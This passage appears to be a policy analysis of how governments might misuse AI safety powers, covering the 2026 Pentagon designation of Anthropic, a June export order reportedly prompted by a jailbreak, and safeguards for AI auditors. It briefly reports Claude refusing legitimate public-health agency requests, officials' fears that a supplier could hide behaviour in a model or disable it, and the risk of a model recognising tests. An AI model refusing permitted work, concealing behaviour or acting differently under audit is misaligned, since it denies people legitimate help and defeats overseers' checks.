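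This problem has already come up in letters to AI companies. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal records and suggested that the companies might have misled consumers. He complained about political bias and made no claim about safety. An attorney general may investigate false advertising, but a chatbot's ranking of presidents is an opinion, and Bailey had the power to sue the companies whose chatbots produced it.

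*Vullo* gives developers limited protection. The Supreme Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true because the case had not reached trial, so the NRA still had to prove them, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The Supreme Court's ruling concerns threats against speech, so a developer whose regulator demanded a data centre in a particular state would need another legal argument, perhaps that the official had solicited a bribe or gone beyond the statute.

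### Purchasing conditions

A government that buys AI models can set conditions that it couldn't easily impose by law. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's stated reasons are accuracy and public trust, and it doesn't describe biased models as dangerous.

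The order's supporters have a reasonable case. Any customer can decide what to buy, and people who ask a government chatbot a question deserve an accurate answer whichever party is in office. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance that relies heavily on documents agencies are to request from sellers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. A developer can largely comply by disclosing the instructions it gives its model, which is much less demanding than passing a political test.

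Someone has to decide which judgements are ideological. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, which conservatives criticise, and names no dogma from the right. A later president could keep the wording and change the examples. The order also directs agencies to write contracts that make a seller pay for removing a model if the seller breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem. A cautious developer might therefore avoid answers that an official could dislike, even accurate ones.

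The condition could also affect people with no connection to the government. Developers often sell essentially the same model to everyone, so a change for one large customer may reach the public. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, the government would have a stronger legal position if it asked for a separate version of a model than if it asked a developer to change the public one.

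Purchasing can also serve safety. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that the Accord's controls and audits may be written into contracts with suppliers. An agency that buys a model to run part of a power grid has good reason to want an audit. But if it waived the audit for a friendly company and insisted on it for a critic, it would be using the requirement to play favourites.

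### Compelled wording

On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the order binds only agencies and contains no penalty. But under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term, and the firm advises companies to think carefully about their wording in bids and filings. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who used the old term "THE ENEMY". He named no punishment, but a company awaiting an agency's decision might avoid the term in case he meant it.

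Trump later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The SEC could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies that keep using the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis. Guidance or staff questions may be more troubling than a rule, because a company that wants the SEC's approval to sell shares has a strong reason to adopt the term under informal pressure.

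A formal rule would face a serious First Amendment challenge. An earlier SEC rule, ordered by Congress, required some companies to state that they had not found their products to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015. The SEC could at least argue that the statement gave investors some information about the product. The term "super intelligence" gives them less, since the order gives it the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now.

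Trump defended the term as accurate, and The Straits Times describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. None of this involves a safety claim, but the order could still affect safety law because it asks for a new legal definition, which Trump's science adviser must draft within 60 days. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some products might no longer be covered by laws that now apply to them, while a broader one could subject companies to regulation they never expected.

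### Inspection and espionage

Inspectors learn things that a rival or a foreign government would like to know. In 1991 the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid evidence, so the inspectors relied on help from national intelligence agencies. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. In December 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

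Iraq had an obvious motive to discredit the inspectors, who had destroyed large stocks of its weapons, but the dispute still gave it a better argument for keeping them out. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a foreign inspector who wanted its training methods or its model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. Ball notes that developers would have to trust their own regulator, and any neighbouring agency with access to the files, not to use the information against them. The European Commission can request a model's source code, but EU law requires it to protect trade secrets, and there is no public evidence that it has passed any to a European competitor.

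Inspectors can reduce the risk by testing a model on the developer's own computers and taking away only the results. Foreign governments can also pursue political aims openly. China, for example, includes political content among its criteria for approving AI services.

### Six questions about a safety measure

Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of an official's motive, but they can often learn enough about the measure to judge whether safety explains it.

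1. Does a law give the official this power? An official who stretches a statute about something else may be improvising in an emergency, or may be avoiding limits that Congress wrote into the proper one.
2. Did the official give specific reasons at the time? Reasons that first appear in response to a lawsuit deserve less trust, as do reasons that keep changing.
3. Did similar products get similar treatment? If two models have the same dangerous ability and the official restricts only one, the ability doesn't explain the decision.
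4. Is the measure in proportion to the danger? A flaw in one model rarely justifies cancelling every contract with the company that made it.
5. Can the company get a prompt review by someone independent of the official? An official with good evidence has less reason to avoid one.
6. Is the official in an unrelated dispute with the company? A threat made during that dispute, or an offer to lift the measure if the company gives in, is especially strong evidence of a pretext.

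According to the NRA, Vullo had authority over insurers, found real breaches, and offered to overlook them if the insurers cut ties with gun groups. That offer would reveal a misuse of her powers that the question about legal authority would not. No single answer is decisive, however, because an official may dislike a company and still be right that its model is dangerous.

National security officials can object that doing their job properly would count against them on several of these questions. Publishing their reasons might expose a spy or show attackers an unrepaired weakness. A hearing also takes time. Suppose officials fear that a model is helping attackers cause $100 million of damage a day, and a hearing would take ten days. Waiting would cost $1 billion if the fear is correct. Withdrawing the model at once would cost a developer that earns $2 million a day $20 million if the fear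 is wrong. On those figures, officials should withdraw the model before the hearing if the chance that the fear is correct is above about 2 per cent.

The argument is sound, but it justifies only acting before the hearing. After ten days, the official has had time to hold one, so the argument no longer justifies continuing without it. The official also supplies the figures and can make almost any withdrawal look urgent by exaggerating the damage. Someone else therefore has to examine the evidence afterwards, in private if necessary.

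American courts have required some due process even when a president acts on security grounds. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The government could keep the classified evidence secret, and the court did not decide whether the projects were a threat.

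## The two United States actions against Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing the company's Claude models from military systems. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from two newly launched Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Officials cited national security both times. The Pentagon had to defend its March decision in court, so much of the evidence about that decision is public.

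### The quarrel over two limits

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the later dispute. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

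For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. But that autumn it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand did not single out Anthropic.

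Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law was written before AI could piece together so much about a person. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that commanders answer to elected leaders and cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations they may carry out. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government when three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

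On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The Pentagon was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

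More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed the ban on commercial dealings.

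### What the designation rested on

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo finished on 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael described AI models as easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

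The designation rested on supply security, the fear that a supplier might tamper with its own product, and not on a safety test. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version of Claude before deploying it, but Michael cited no failed test, and the government's file contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the quarrel. The case therefore offers little evidence of how officials might misuse an evaluation, but it is good evidence of what they can do to a developer with a security power that doesn't require one.

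The lawsuit undercut much of Michael's argument. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. That risk is real in principle, since nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its inner workings, but it applies to every AI supplier. According to Lin, the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was the government's distrust of the company.

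The government gave two examples to justify its distrust. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second example, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop it. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably find that offer alarming, but it also shows that Anthropic was bargaining openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

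### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the two designations under different statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued over one designation in California and the other in Washington. On 26 March Lin blocked the first designation and both social media orders while she considered the case. On 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

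Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The table compares the two decisions, relying on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* for the appeals court's.

| Issue | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
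| Does the supplier need a hostile purpose? | Yes, and the record showed none | No, because training limits into Claude can count as "manipulating" it |
| Did Hegseth properly rule out milder measures? | No, he only asserted that none would do | Yes, he could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
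| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington decision, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Those intentions did not matter under the law before them. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse a task that the contract allowed.

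The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and the statutes don't explain why. Lin pointed out that Hegseth and Trump had tied the punishment to Anthropic's attitude and ideology, and had acted the day after Amodei's public statement. The Washington majority pointed to the years in which Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety without any reprisal. Both inferences are fair. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin also had to rule on the social media orders, which went much further than the designation. But she found the same motive in the designation itself, because Michael had listed Anthropic's public statements among his reasons.

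One email in the courts' evidence on motive can support either side. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin thought nobody would write this to a company he believed might sabotage military software. The government argued that officials trying to punish speech would have stopped negotiating. The email is good evidence that officials did not sincerely fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that they were retaliating, because officials who only wanted the contract clause might have used the designation to get it, whatever Amodei had said in public. That would still misuse a power meant for supply-chain threats.

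Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage mentioned beside it in the statute, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction officials disliked. An article by lawyers in National Law Review argues that, under the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because of an ordinary feature that lets it cut off customers who don't pay. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticises the ruling as too broad. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, and its members have their own contracts to protect.

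On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

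Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had announced no decision by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

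Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought a different model. Anthropic objects to the measures the government took beyond that. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, and because of Lin's injunction, nobody could check it against actual losses. The Washington judges were sceptical that Anthropic's reputation had been harmed, noting reports that investors had come to value the company at more than $900 billion since the ban.

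### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It was meant to give the public many of the abilities of the Mythos models, which only selected organisations could use. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

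The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A company that sells over the internet can't quickly check every user's citizenship, so an order that covers only foreigners can have the effect of withdrawing the product from everyone. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic, an interested party, said in its statement that the government had cited national security without specifying the concern. The company believed the reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. By its account, officials had orally described one possible jailbreak, which an outside party that Anthropic did not name had brought to them. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it would allow only a limited set of forbidden tasks, and argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant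 to jailbreaks. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process, but that this order did not meet that standard.

The government has a serious case even if Anthropic's statement is entirely accurate. A model that can find weaknesses in software could help an attacker break into a hospital or a power company, and even a narrow bypass is enough if it unlocks that ability. Officials who learn of a bypass three days after a launch can't know how many people have found it. Anthropic was also judging how serious a fault in its own product was, with sales of a new model at stake.

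Access returned after about 18 days. Officials may have lifted an emergency order once the company had repaired a fault, or they may have wanted a concession and got it. The timing fits both explanations equally well, so the terms on which access returned are better evidence of why officials restored it.

Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, then under its old name, access to its major new models before and after their release. If CAISI had tested Fable 5 before the launch and missed the bypass, that would support the view that tests can't prove a model safe. If it had found the bypass and officials had allowed the launch, an emergency order three days later would be much harder to justify.

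### How far courts can review an export control

*Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) describes the order as an export-control directive. The main American law on exports of commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, a company may need a Commerce Department licence to send technology abroad. It may also need one to show controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which officials treat as an export to that person's country. This would explain why an order could apply to Anthropic's own staff. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so a company has good reason to comply with an order before contesting it.

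It is doubtful that the 2018 Act covers people who only use a model over the internet, because they receive the model's answers but never a copy of the model. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is a service, not an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have brought remote access under the export rules, but it did not become law that year. The government could much more easily apply the 2018 Act to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the model's files than to a foreign customer who types questions into it.

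Someone harmed by a federal agency can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act, the export law, from that review, so a company would lack most of the usual means of challenging an order under it. Anthropic challenged the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act in California, where the government had to file the documents behind its decision. The public learned from them that the whole justification for the designation was four pages long.

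A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that an official violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing speech or denying the company any chance to respond, or that the official exceeded the powers in the statute. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), an appeals court said that both claims remained available under an earlier export law with a similar exemption. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described the second kind as extremely narrow, available when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition. An argument that officials overestimated the seriousness of a jailbreak would fail as either kind of claim, however good the technical evidence was.

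Delay is another obstacle. In the Pentagon case, Lin acted quickly, but her first order still came 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. At that pace, a company that sued on the day it received an 18-day ban would have gained about one day of sales.

### The six questions applied

The first of the six questions about a safety measure is whether a law gives the official the power to impose it. The answer differs for each of the Pentagon's actions. The appeals court found authority for one designation, Lin found none for the other, and the government stopped defending Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The legal basis for the June order is weaker if officials relied on the 2018 Act for foreign customers, and stronger for foreign employees. Trump's order on voluntary testing, signed ten days before the June order, gave officials no power to require a licence,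 but export controls gave them another way to keep a model from its users.

The Pentagon did badly at giving specific reasons when it acted. Michael wrote his memo after the announcement, and Anthropic received the formal determination only on 19 March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). Michael then told Lin that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, and a week later he discussed only the risk in future versions. In June, by Anthropic's account, the government gave its evidence orally and in little detail. Officials had a sound reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it didn't justify withholding a confidential written explanation from the one company that could fix it.

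It is harder to judge whether similar companies got similar treatment. The demand for "all lawful uses" applied to every AI supplier, which supports the Pentagon's case. But the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, so its position differed from Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company lost.

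All developers train their models to refuse some requests, so competitors' products share the feature that made Anthropic a risk in the appeals court's view. The Pentagon can answer that only Anthropic insisted on limits the department had rejected. For the June order, Fable 5 should be compared with models of similar hacking ability. If officials knew of an equally serious bypass in a competitor's model and let that model stay on sale, the bypass in Fable 5 would not explain why they acted against it. Jailbreaks in older, weaker models would prove little, because a successful attack on them gives the attacker less.

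The social media orders were far out of proportion to the fear of sabotaged weapons systems. That fear can't explain why an agency that supervises housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that supplies the army could not buy Claude for its own accounts. The designation was narrower. The Pentagon argued that if it only ended its own contract, Claude would remain in products that other contractors sold to it, which is a reasonable concern. But Michael didn't raise it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors.

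The June order fits its apparent purpose poorly. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might have been the best person to fix it. Export law works by controlling what foreigners receive, and officials who wanted to act within hours may have used it because it was the power they had. If so, the mismatch is better evidence that Congress had given them no suitable emergency power over AI models than that they had a hidden motive.

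The Pentagon gave Anthropic 30 days to ask the department to reconsider the designation, but only after it had taken effect. The government's negotiator also assessed the risk, although the department's own rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. An independent assessment might have corrected within days the mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models. The company had even less protection in June, because the law limits challenges to export controls.

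The last question is whether the company was in an unrelated dispute with the official. During a contract negotiation, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused a clause, which is the strongest evidence of pretext in either case. His supporters can reply that the dispute was related, because a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses is a reason to doubt that its product will work when needed. That reply justifies buying from someone else, but it is a weaker justification for telling other companies not to deal with Anthropic.

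The timing of the June order is weak evidence that it was revenge. The order came only three weeks after the appeals court heard the Pentagon case, when the government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, but much of the government was also cooperating with the company. In April White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the NSA had begun to use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials who depended on Anthropic for cyber defence had reason to want its models secure and little reason to want the company ruined.

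### Evidence that could settle the motives

The argument that the government retaliated is strongest for the announcements of 27 February, because the reasons Trump and Hegseth gave publicly were largely about the company's politics and attitude. For the designation, the government says it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Officials' messages from the last week of February might confirm or refute this, as might the Pentagon's treatment of another supplier that quietly refuses the same clause. If that supplier only loses the contract, the government's claim will look much less credible.

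Evidence of a real security concern would have to date from before the quarrel. A failed test, or a warning from Pentagon engineers in 2025 that Claude might refuse lawful military tasks, would have helped the government a great deal. The clearance and contracts of that year suggest that nobody senior was worried then, but a limit can look harmless on paper and become serious when commanders start to rely on a model in combat. Michael could have made that argument with examples from military use. His closest example was the incident at the public health agency, which involved a different version of the product.

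The decisive evidence about the June order is technical. If the bypass gave users serious help with attacks on computer systems, and officials or their testers had confirmed this before 12 June, the order was a defensible emergency measure, though badly targeted. It would support the same conclusion if officials set a condition that Anthropic repair the bypass. If they set a condition that Anthropic drop its lawsuits, accept the Pentagon's clause or stop criticising the administration, that would be strong evidence that they had used the bypass as a pretext. An independent laboratory could test the bypass on the original version of Fable 5 without publishing the bypass, but only if Anthropic kept that version and the government shared what it had received.

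## Safeguards that protect auditors and regulators from companies

Most proposals for protecting auditors change who pays them, who can dismiss them, what they can see or who checks their work. Financial auditors have worked under such rules for decades. Hardly anyone has tried them on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from audits of factories and company accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapt many of these rules to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it.

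### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Under a common pool, every frontier developer pays a levy into a fund that pays the auditors, so an auditor who writes a harsh report still gets the fee. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a fairly thorough audit at $1 million or more, and of continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. If six developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the levy would have to raise $30 million annually. An equal share would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

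In the Gujarat trial, a package of reforms that included central payment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) similarly found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, based on nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. That study did not randomly assign who paid, so the factories that paid may have differed in other ways.

If auditors are paid from a pooled fund, they depend on whoever runs it. If an industry association runs it, the developers are still collectively the client. If a government department runs it, an official can stop funding an auditor who clears an unpopular company. Insurers could also pay for audits, and they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer pays only up to its policy limit. If that limit is $500 million, it loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion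 one, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to distinguish between those risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular arrangement because there is so little evidence.

Assigning auditors to companies at random stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor, and it removes the auditor's reason to seek a reputation for leniency. This requires enough competent auditors, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one of them has a conflict of interest, the developer can cultivate relationships with the other two. Random assignment could also give the most complicated company a new auditor.

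Rotation limits how many years of fees an auditor can lose by being strict. Since 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years, and the European Union generally requires such companies to change their audit firm after ten. In the factory study, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, which supports rotating individual auditors. A fixed term protects an auditor only if the company can't end it early. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since an auditor who needs six months to understand a developer's systems spends a quarter of a two-year term learning.

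An auditor may also go easy on a client to sell it other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar separation for AI, along with a limit on how much an auditor earns from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers could hardly comply, since even with six equal clients it would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each.

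### Second checks and penalties

If a second auditor repeats one audit in three, and a repeat exposes a false report four times out of five, an auditor who understates a fault has about a 27 per cent chance of being caught. In the earlier example of an auditor who earns $1 million a year from a developer, that is enough to remove the gain from lying, because the threshold is 25 per cent.

Financial auditing has a permanent version of this check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. He reported in 2016 that the auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and disclosed more weaknesses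 in clients' controls. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

A second check of an audit can fail if both auditors run the same flawed test, or if auditors take turns checking one another and trade favours. Inspectors who do no audits of their own have less reason to trade favours.

Liability for false reports increases the penalty for auditors who are caught, but like developers, they can't pay more than they own. A ban from auditing may therefore deter a small non-profit auditor more than liability would. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the report personally may also help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

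Heavy penalties for auditors can backfire. After a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm collapsed, leaving four large international accounting firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Officials who relied on three or four competent AI auditors would hesitate to ban one of them. Fear of lawsuits might also make auditors hedge their findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

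### Access and the right to publish

A law can stop a developer from withdrawing access, as the EU's AI Act does for tests by the European Commission. A contract can at least specify what the auditor may see and name someone to settle disagreements quickly. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

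Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. To prevent this, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and technology may eventually let each side hide its material from the other. UK AISI and Anthropic have tried software for this from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Guaranteed access does little good if the company shows the auditor a different product from the one it sells. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI auditor can guard against this by recording statistical patterns in the answers of the model it tests, then checking that the model on sale produces the same patterns.

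A right to publish lets the auditor release its conclusions by a fixed date, even if the company dislikes them. The company could object only to factual errors, secrets, and details that would help attackers, and someone independent would have to settle the objections. As a partial solution, METR has read the full version of a developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Nobody has measured whether a right to publish makes AI evaluators more frank.

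### Staff who may change sides

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and the body that checks it. The wait makes a job offer less valuable as a reward for leniency, and keeps former employees from judging work they helped with. But it shrinks the supply of experts, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. That rule can be hard on former employees of a private company, who may not be able to sell their shares at short notice.

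Governments can also hire their own experts and pay them well. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that a government could deter corruption by paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and firing anyone it caught. High pay deters an official from hiding a finding only if the official is likely to be caught. Governments also have to compete with frontier developers, which can offer shares as well as a salary. Even so, an agency with its own experts doesn't have to accept a company's explanation of its test results.

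Stein and colleagues recommend funding safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. Fees grow with the industry, but companies that negotiate them may gain influence, as critics of the FDA's fees have pointed out. A levy fixed in law would give companies fewer chances to bargain.

### Public or private auditors

Whether a government should do the audits itself depends on the kind of audit, in the view of Stein and colleagues. From their comparison of nine industries, they derived a choice in three steps:

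1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the danger is severe or poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive, or the company's claims are expensive to verify.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. Many routine audits favour private firms, because a public agency would struggle to hire enough people.
3. Match the auditor to the answers. Critical audits go to a public body or to auditors it appoints, while auditors chosen by the company can do well-understood, standardised ones.

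Public bodies play a large part in audits in aviation and of cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Private firms collect and judge most of the evidence on radio devices, because these are numerous and less dangerous.

Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the tests of advanced AI that concern national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check management procedures, much of the security, and performance on standard questions. Stein and colleagues expect that gathering evidence on a single threat might take up to 12 people. Testing one model for four threats could then occupy 48 people, and two models at once 96, which helps to explain their estimate of hundreds of staff.

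Stein and colleagues assume, without testing it, that an arrangement suited to an industry's conditions will tend to work. They measure those conditions with rough proxies, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. They also suggest that some public test teams might include senior staff of the developer. These staff would know the model best, but they should not have a say in judging it.

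### Competing private regulators

A more radical idea is to let private organisations regulate the companies. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license several private regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. Each AI company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete by finding better or cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed.

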